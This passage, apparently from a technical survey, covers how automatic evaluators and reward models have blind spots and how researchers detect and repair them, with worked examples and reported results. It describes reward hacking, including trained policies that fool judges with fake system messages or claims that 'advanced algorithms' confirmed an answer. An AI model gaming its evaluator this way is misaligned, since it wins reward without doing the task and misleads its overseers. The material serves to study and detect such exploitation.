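Almost any edit changes a numerical score a little, so the tester has to decide how large a drop counts as detecting an error. The tester can use the harmless edits to set this threshold. If 95% of them lower the score by less than 0.4, then a metric misses an error that lowers it by only 0.1. By this standard, COMET would miss many wrong numbers. FOCUS, the benchmark of planted flaws, also includes harmless edits, so testers can make the same comparison for AI judges.

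Suppose an evaluator catches all 300 wrong dates in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the evaluator would have to catch about 3,000 errors without a miss. The calculation assumes independent trials, and 300 wrong dates in the same ten biographies would be worth much less than 300 trials.

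The limit also applies only to wrong dates of the kind in the test, not to missing steps in a proof or any flaw that nobody thought to plant. Editing can also leave other clues, such as a clumsy phrase around the new date. An evaluator that reacts to such a clue may still miss the same error in a policy's fluent writing.

### Searching where two metrics disagree

A search algorithm can find flaws that nobody has listed. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduced a way to compare two metrics by searching for the images on which they disagree most. The search holds one metric's score fixed and finds two images, one that the other metric scores as high as possible and one that it scores as low as possible. People then compare the two images. If they see a clear difference in quality, the metric with the fixed score is wrong, because it rates both images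 the same. The search then swaps the metrics and repeats.

Wang and Simoncelli explain the idea with two formulas for how strongly a bright square stands out from a darker background. One formula takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40. It finds these two pairs:

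| What stays fixed | Background | Square | Difference | Difference divided by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

If people consistently say that the 30 on 10 stands out more than the 100 on 80, their answers refute the difference formula. If they can't choose between the 20 on 10 and the 100 on 50, the ratio formula has passed this test. Reaching the same conclusions with random pairs would take many more comparisons.

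For photographs, the search starts from a noisy copy and changes its pixels in small steps. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the metric to hold fixed and $g_2$ the gradient of the metric to change. Each step follows

$$g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1,$$

which is $g_2$ without the part that would alter the fixed metric.

Wang and Simoncelli used this search to compare the mean squared difference between pixels with SSIM, the single-scale version of the MS-SSIM formula. They made 200 pairs of images from ten photographs at ten noise levels, and five people judged the pairs. At low noise levels, people did no better than guessing. At medium and high levels, they found it much easier to tell apart images with the same pixel difference than images with the same SSIM, so SSIM was the better metric. But some pairs with the same SSIM also differed visibly, so SSIM was not a good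 metric at every level.

A pair that people can easily tell apart is firm evidence against the fixed metric, but one that looks the same proves little because the search can get stuck before it reaches the worst case. The method also can't find an error that both metrics make, since they don't disagree about it. To test for inheritance, one could compare two metrics that differ only in their backbone. Every disagreement would come from the backbone, and people would decide which metric is wrong.

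*Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, adapts the approach for cases where people can rate only a few images. *MAD Competition Usage*, from plenoptic, documents software that runs the original search.

### The changes a network registers most and least

With only one network, researchers can find which small changes to an image move the network's features the most and the least. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) calculated these two changes and tested whether people also found them the most and least noticeable.

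The calculation starts with the Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. If $u$ is a small change to the image, the features move by a distance of

$$\lVert Ju \rVert = \sqrt{u^\top J^\top J\, u}.$$

Among all changes of the same size, the eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the largest eigenvalue moves the features most, and the eigenvector with the smallest moves them least. These two eigenvectors are the eigen-distortions. If people perceived images as the network encodes them, the amount of each distortion they need to notice it would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

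In the earlier example of a backbone that outputs the look of an image and a tenth of its structure, the two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. The backbone therefore predicts that a change in structure must be ten times as large as a change in look for people to notice it equally well. If people notice changes of the same size equally well, the backbone is not sensitive enough to structure.

For a picture with 268,203 color values, the matrix $J^\top J$ would have about 72 billion entries. To avoid storing it, Berardino and colleagues started with random noise, then repeatedly multiplied the noise by the matrix and rescaled the result. The direction with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and soon dominates. To find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the matrix and repeated the procedure.

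They applied this to six layers of VGG16, a version of the backbone used in LPIPS. Ten people looked at six photographs with varying amounts of each distortion, and the threshold was the amount they could detect 75% of the time. Early layers predicted human sensitivity moderately well, and deeper layers did worse. The changes that deeper layers responded to least were generally easier for people to see than the changes that early layers responded to least.

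Berardino and colleagues then fitted three models to human ratings of distorted images and tested them on held-out ratings. A general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, a weighted combination of VGG16's layers reached 0.84, and a 12-parameter model of early human vision reached 0.82. Testing the models with eigen-distortions gave a very different ranking, which the held-out ratings had not revealed. The 12-parameter model was clearly the best, and the other two did somewhat worse than VGG16's early layers, which had not been fitted to the ratings.

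Eigen-distortions describe only small changes around one image, so they won't produce a change as large as a sixth finger. Model metamers can lie much further from the original, but people still have to judge them. People may also notice a change without minding it. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) builds on a method that finds the small change to which two networks differ most in sensitivity.

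To find excess sensitivity, testers need changes that people can't see. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) searched for them in *MAME* by altering photographs in directions supplied by an adversarially trained network. A computer made each new image within seconds, using the participant's previous answers to decide how large to make the change. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early-layer features than in its late-layer features. Changes just too small to see would make good harmless edits for a perturbation test.

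### Why the search is harder in text

Both searches depend on small steps, which text doesn't allow. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but no token lies halfway between "1970" and "1980". A program can take small steps in the numbers that represent tokens inside a language model, but it usually ends at a point that matches no token. Even changing a single token can make a true sentence false, so text has no equivalent of a faint distortion.

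Exhaustive token search scores every possible one-token answer. Trying every text is practical only for very short ones, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, researchers can collect many existing texts and pick those on which two evaluators disagree most.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this with ten reward models. They took 1,000 prompts, with five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, and rescaled every reward model's scores to the range from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$, they selected the pairs of answers with the largest values of

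$$\left|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\right|.$$

If $A$ scores the first answer 0.5 higher and $B$ scores the second 0.3 higher, the value is 0.8. Luo and colleagues kept ten pairs of answers for each of the 45 pairings of reward models and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer in each pair was better.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs, although it ranked much higher on the benchmark RewardBench 2 than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which agreed on 91.6%. The low figure doesn't mean that the V2 model is usually wrong. The ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%, as expected if only one of two disagreeing models can be right each time.

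Comparing two of the reward models comes close to a backbone swap, because both belong to the same Skywork series and have the same number of parameters. The one built on Qwen3 agreed with Claude on 37.6% of its pairs, and the one built on Llama 3.1 on 24.9%. But each figure comes from only 90 pairs, and the two models were tested on different pairs. Claude could also share a blind spot with the winning reward models, which would make a shared error look like a strength.

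People could give the verdicts instead of Claude at moderate cost, since the whole study needed only 450. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition (2024)* uses the same idea to choose test cases for people, but it compares language models rather than evaluators. The method can find only flaws that occur in the collected texts, and a policy in training may later write something that none of the 20 language models would.

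### Warning signs during training

A training run constantly produces new outputs, so it can expose flaws that no earlier test contained. The usual check is to score these outputs with a held-out evaluator as well. If the training evaluator's score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, someone should read the outputs.

The held-out evaluator should have a different backbone, because two evaluators with the same blind spot will both reward the flaw. Even with a different backbone, it may miss the flaw, since Zhou's policy also fooled judges from other families. A gap between the scores shows where to look, but either evaluator could be wrong.

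Held-out judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a signal that needs no second grader, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers normally with how it answers when it has the grading rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$).
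3. Calculate it again for the same answer without the rubric ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$).
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

If a token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, it contributes $\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.5 = -0.22$ to the gap. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it. If the policy instead learns tricks that raise only the training evaluator's scores, the gap should stop closing.

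In all four main training runs, the gap correlated strongly with the score from the held-out judges (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the held-out score's peak. The training evaluator's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, even in the two where the held-out score peaked much earlier.

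The signal depends on how the policy interprets the rubric, so it can't reveal a criterion that the policy and the evaluator misinterpret in the same way. It also can't reveal a flaw that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Testing automated detectors with planted biases

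In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so nobody can tell whether a detector found it on time. Wang and colleagues solved this problem in June 2026 with CHERRL, the testbed they used for their experiments with biased judges. In CHERRL, they know how much of each score comes from the added bonus.

They define the start of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus is above a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers contain the rewarded feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, which gave a range of plausible starting points for each run. The range was 4 steps wide in the sharpest case and 142 in the most gradual.

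Their detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that gets the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from a run, but no information about the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature occurs, and then narrows down when it began to spread. Wang and colleagues compared it with a general coding agent, Claude Code, and with simple monitors that read three answers at each of 16 steps, one step at a time. The results for the six runs with hacking were:

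| Detector | Runs flagged | Estimates within the range | Total distance outside the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 4 | 11 steps |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 3 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 2 | 80 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 3 | 86 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 1 | 224 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 3 | 329 steps |
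| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 0 | 172 steps, over 3 runs |
| Simple monitor that also gets the score | 3 of 6 | 0 | 255 steps, over 3 runs |

RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus cost about five cents per run. Claude Code did worse with the same model, so RHDA's better result probably came from its search procedure. The simple monitors could not compare early answers with late ones, and a polite closing phrase looks harmless unless you see that it appears in nearly every answer.

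All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm in a sound run. The planted biases also left visible traces, such as favored words or self-praise, and a subtle factual error would be harder to spot. RHDA can also estimate accurately when hacking starts but misidentify the problem. In one run where the judge rewarded self-praise, the version with Qwen3.5-397B was only one step off the reference starting point but described the problem as a formatting template.

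### How many human labels a judge can save

In the end, people have to decide whether a suspected flaw matters and how common it is. One way to reduce the cost is to let an AI judge grade many answers, have people grade a few of the same ones, and use the overlap to correct the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a large set of answers. On a small sample that people also graded, they accept 10 percentage points more than the judge does. The corrected estimate is 90%. With $n$ answers graded by both and $N$ graded only by the judge, it is

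$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right),$$

where $s$ is a person's verdict and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's, each 0 or 1.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labeling this can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of verdict, then no unbiased method that treats the verdicts as black boxes can make $n$ human labels worth more than

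$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many answers the judge grades. They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. Under that condition, a judge can save at most half the human labels.

If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time, although its verdicts contain no information. The most useful judge with the same 90% agreement catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so 556 human labels with the judge's help are as useful as 1,000 without it. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible $\rho^2$ for a judge that agrees with people only as often as the one that accepts everything approaches 0.5.

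In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model it judges.

Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would also avoid the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers. But those rates can change during training. By the end of training, Zhou's judge accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers, so error rates measured earlier would have made the trained policy look much better than it was.

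High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so a ranking is reliable only when the scores differ by more than 10 points. By contrast, a judge that was right 60% of the time but made random errors ranked models almost perfectly. The ranking's accuracy depends mostly on whether the errors favor particular models, as they do when a judge prefers answers from models in its own family.

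### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to summarize patients' medical records. The training evaluator is a reward model built on backbone A and trained on clinicians' preferences. COMET has trouble with numbers, so the developer might check whether the reward model detects wrong doses. The results below are invented.

The developer checks the backbone, the original language model, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct dose and a wrong one in 300 records. Backbone A gives the wrong dose the higher probability in 18% of cases, while backbone B, a model of similar size from another family, does so in 5%. This is a reason to be suspicious of backbone A, but preference training might still remove the difference.

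The developer edits summaries of the 300 records either by writing a wrong dose or by writing the correct dose differently ("0.5 g" for "500 mg"). Clinicians check a sample of the edits. The developer sets the margin at the drop in score that only 5% of the harmless edits exceed, and counts a wrong dose as missed if it lowers the score by no more than that. The reward model misses 96 of the 300 wrong doses, or 32%.

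The reward model might cut off long records before it reaches the dose. To test this, the developer supplies only the paragraph with the dose, just as Kumar and colleagues changed what their judges received while keeping the judges the same. The misses fall from 96 to 90, so missing evidence explains few of them.

**Swap the backbone.** The developer trains a second reward model on backbone B with the same preferences, and then retrains both with 2,000 added comparisons between right and wrong doses. Each is trained several times with different seeds, and the margin is set again for each one. On new records, the average share of wrong doses missed is:

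| Backbone | Original preferences | With dose comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 21% |
| B | 11% | 4% |

Changing only the backbone removes about two-thirds of the misses, so backbone A is a cause. The preference data are also a cause, since adding dose comparisons helps both reward models. If both models had started at 32% and fallen to 4%, the data would have been the most likely cause. If both had stayed at 32%, the developer would have to try more flexible readouts before concluding that the two backbones share a weakness.

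**Disagreements between reward models can reveal flaws nobody listed.** The developer takes several thousand summaries by the untrained policy and picks the 100 pairs on which the two original reward models disagree most. Clinicians choose the better summary in each pair without seeing the scores. Their choices show that the reward model on backbone A often gives the higher score to summaries that leave out the word "not", as in "not allergic to penicillin". The developer then adds a perturbation test for that error.

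**Estimating the exposure.** The untrained policy writes a wrong dose in 1% of its summaries, and the reward model misses 32% of these errors. With 256 summaries per step, it misses about 0.8 wrong doses per step, or roughly 250 in 300 steps. Some of Lyu and colleagues' policies began to exploit a pattern after a similar number of rewards, so the risk is worth taking seriously, although their task and judges were different.

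**Watching the run.** The developer trains the policy against the reward model on backbone A and uses the reward model on backbone B as the held-out evaluator. Without a rubric, the developer can't measure the self-internalization gap. The training score rises throughout, but the held-out score levels off after step 200. Clinicians then check summaries from a few widely spaced checkpoints and find wrong doses in 1% at step 100, 3% at step 200 and 9% at step 300. They read more summaries from the steps in between to see when the increase began, and check whether summaries with wrong doses still earn high rewards.

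**Repeating the run with the other backbone tests whether backbone A caused the increase in wrong doses.** The policy might have made more of these errors under any reward, so the developer trains a fresh copy of it against the original reward model on backbone B, with the same prompts and settings, and clinicians check the doses again. If wrong doses stay near 1% over repeated runs, the policy's flaw came from backbone A. If they also climb to 9%, the reward model did inherit a blind spot, but that doesn't explain what the policy learned.

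## What happens when a known blind spot is closed

After an audit confirms a blind spot, the obvious response is to correct the evaluator so that exploiting the flaw no longer earns a reward, then retrain the policy. If the evaluator has only a few serious flaws, repeating this should eventually remove them all. But a policy that can no longer exploit one flaw may start to exploit another, which could be harder to notice.

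### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this objection on a familiar bias of reward models, their preference for long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model with a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They trained the model four times at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

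| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

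Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. But stated confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot, so some of the fall may have a simpler cause, such as the policy leaving out reasoning that had helped it find the answer. Either way, a developer who checked only answer length would have judged the repair a success.

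### Why a repair can pass its test and still fail

Developers often test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the collection.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the length $\ell$ and confidence $c$ of a policy's answers follow a two-dimensional Gaussian before training, and that the reward is $w_\ell\,\ell + w_c\,c$. If training reaches the best possible policy, whose probabilities are the original ones multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, the average confidence changes by

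$$\beta\left(w_\ell\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,c) + w_c\,\mathrm{Var}(c)\right).$$

Removing length from the reward deletes the first term. If $\beta w_\ell$ is 1 and the covariance is −0.5, so that this policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, average confidence ends up 0.5 higher than without the repair. If the covariance is +0.5, it ends up 0.5 lower. The covariance depends on the policy's own answers, so a test on other models' answers can't measure it.

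The proof uses a similar construction. With the same evaluator, repair and test collection, changing only the starting policy can produce any of four outcomes:

| Outcome | True quality | Other biases |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |

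Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. One correction estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that part. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But the selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models now favored shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school math problems, all five favored longer answers, and in one case the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points. The other correction removes a direction in the features that a linear probe has linked to length, and still improved results for four of the five models.

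Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift from the corrected bias to another one. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These checks can still miss a shift to a bias that nobody measured.

### Blocking one pattern by rule

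Lyu and colleagues tested a simpler repair in their study of which flaws a policy exploits first. They repeated four runs on hard math problems with the same starting policies and judges, but added a rule that rejected one of the 14 planted patterns regardless of the judge's verdict. The policy still exploited the judge in all four runs.

In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it had exploited a different one first in the original run. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

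Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted fake system messages, but the policy instead exploited the claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted fake system messages 30% of the time and the "advanced algorithms" claim 61% of the time, compared with 26% of the starting policy's answers overall. By the advantage formula from the earlier experiments, the average advantage was about +0.09 for a fake system message and about +0.80 for the "advanced algorithms" claim.

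These runs favor the objection because Lyu and colleagues had planted the other patterns. The policy therefore already produced an alternative when the rule blocked one. A policy without planted patterns might take much longer to find the next flaw. The study also tested xVerify-0.5B-I, a judge with almost none of these flaws, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. None of the six runs against it led to exploitation. Closing one of many flaws may therefore achieve little, but if the evaluator rejects all the patterns a policy is likely to produce, the policy doesn't always find another flaw within 300 steps.

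### Adding an evaluator for the missing quality

Developers can also keep a flawed reward unchanged and add a second one for what it misses. Hong and colleagues did this for image generators with ArtifactReward, an artifact judge they built from Qwen2.5-VL and about 200 example images. They began with a one-line question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images the judge had misclassified, used them to criticize and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. One resulting prompt mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

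On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward reached an accuracy of 80%, higher than any of the existing rewards. Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro again with ArtifactReward added to each of the earlier rewards, and GPT-4o graded the realism of the images:

| Original reward | 1-billion-parameter model | With ArtifactReward | 7-billion-parameter model | With ArtifactReward |
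|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism that HPS alone had caused in the larger model. With HPS, that model's attractiveness score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues consider an expected drawback of less exaggerated color. But ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the test pairs, so a generator could learn to produce artifacts that ArtifactReward misses.

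### A comparison network that keeps changing

A fixed network gives a generator plenty of time to exploit its gaps. Gao and colleagues therefore added a network that keeps training alongside the generator. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the Fréchet distances from three fixed networks and adds the distance from a trainable copy of Inception-v3. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The generator changes to reduce all the distances.
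2. The trainable network changes to increase its own distance between real and generated images, so that its features emphasize whatever still separates them.

The second step has an easy shortcut. If the network multiplies all its features by 10, the Fréchet distance grows a hundredfold without exposing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features $\psi(x)$, using the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real images:

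$$\bar{\psi}(x) = (\psi(x) - \mu)(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. With one feature, whitening amounts to subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a change of scale cancels out. The smallest JiT generator ended with an FID of 10.69 without whitening and 0.79 with it. Training on the three fixed networks alone gave an FID of 1.00.

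Scores also improved on the three held-out networks (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). The average ratio across them, which is 1 for real validation photographs, fell from 8.45 to 6.03 for the smallest JiT and from 5.46 to 3.20 for the next larger one. Gains were smaller for generators that were already good. For the largest pMF, a generator built to work in one step, the ratio fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

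Adding a second copy of Inception-v3 with frozen weights made the results worse, so the benefit came from training the copy. Pretraining also mattered. When the trainable copy started from random weights, the held-out ratio fell only to 7.63.

An adapting network can also expose differences that the Fréchet formula would otherwise miss. For example, FID was zero for the feature that is always −1 or +1 in generated images. If the network learns to output the feature's absolute value instead, the average is about 0.80 for real images and 1 for generated ones, so FID is no longer zero.

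### Retraining reward models on better comparisons

Reward models also react to changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. Wu and colleagues, who measured this with reWordBench, trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. For an answer that people rated $s$, the loss is

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2.$$

The first term rewards accurate scores and the second penalizes any difference between the two versions' scores. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 in most experiments. On difficult conversations, the alterations in reWordBench lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 points, but the paraphrase-trained model's by only 8.7. A model given the paraphrases as ordinary extra training data lost 12.9 points. Training with the penalty also helped with alterations that were not paraphrases.

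Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original conversations but rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues argue that the original score partly reflects overfitting. But training for invariance can also create a blind spot. If a paraphrase accidentally changes a date, the second term trains the reward model to ignore the error.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by adding two kinds of training pairs. For the first problem, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. For the second problem, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model learns to ignore differences in length or style. Average accuracy on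 RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, with larger gains in safety and reasoning.

### Editing only the readout

Retraining takes data and computing power. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, instead edit the final linear layer of a finished reward model and leave the backbone alone. They first train a small network to identify attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the backbone's features. For each attribute, they find the direction $C$ in which the features change along with it, and then adjust the weights $w$ of the linear layer:

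$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

If $w$ is (2, 1), $C$ is (1, 1) and $\lambda$ is 1, the new weights are (0.5, −0.5). Raising both of an answer's features by 1 used to add 3 points to its score, and now adds none. The edit also removes any useful information that lies along $C$, so Liu and colleagues limit how much it may lower accuracy on validation data. For a new dataset, they use the answers and their scores, but not people's preferences, to choose which attributes to correct.

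Averaged over five reward models, the share of comparisons judged correctly was:

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with an earlier method | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

A single edit therefore raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from human choices that conflict with surface style. But after several edits, the models were still right only about half the time on this benchmark, no better than guessing. The edits there mostly removed a misleading preference without making the models good at recognizing the better answer.

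Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO against one of the edited models. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward and to 285 with the edited reward. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost the same with both rewards, but the sycophancy rate was 0.11 with the original reward and 0.03 with the edited one. These measures wouldn't reveal a loss of factual accuracy like the one caused by the length penalty.

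### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

If the rubric is fixed during training, a policy can earn credit repeatedly with one trick, such as a tidy summary that satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

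Suppose one response beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first response's lead has a standard deviation of 2, and the second's only 1. The reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore noisier than the reward for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

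They trained Qwen3 models using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate medical and science questions. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's scores were:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late in training | Science, best score | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
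| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria ignored. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results in the later steps than using the full rubric. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences in medicine could be chance.

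Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the results further.

### Which repairs can reach the backbone

By the factoring argument, no edit to the readout can recover a difference that the backbone has lost. A second evaluator with another backbone can, because the combined score becomes $g(\phi_1(x), \phi_2(x))$, and two outputs are impossible to separate only if both backbones give them the same features. The remedies therefore differ in whether they could remove an inherited blind spot:

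| Remedy | What it changes | Could it remove an inherited blind spot? | What scored the trained model or chosen outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Adds an evaluator with another backbone | Yes, if the added backbone registers the flaw | GPT-4o and two fine-tuned judges |
| AdvFD | Backbone, throughout training | Yes, if the network learns to register the flaw | Fréchet distances from other networks |
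| Paraphrase training | Training data and loss | Only if retraining improves the backbone's features | Llama-3-70B |
| BiasReducer | Readout | No, but it can correct how the score uses the features | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Rubric Dropout | Reward during optimization | No, but it can make the flaw less profitable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

AdvFD comes closest to a direct test, since there is strong evidence that FID inherits a blind spot from Inception-v3. But AdvFD's main results are more Fréchet distances, supported by sample images, and the networks used to compute those distances could share a blind spot with the ones used in training.

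The check on paraphrase training is less independent, because Llama-3-70B both wrote the training paraphrases and judged the resulting answers. Wu and colleagues used the reward model trained on paraphrases to improve a language model's answers, and Llama preferred these to answers improved with an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The reward model may have learned to ignore differences that Llama also misses. People could check for this by comparing a sample of the answers.
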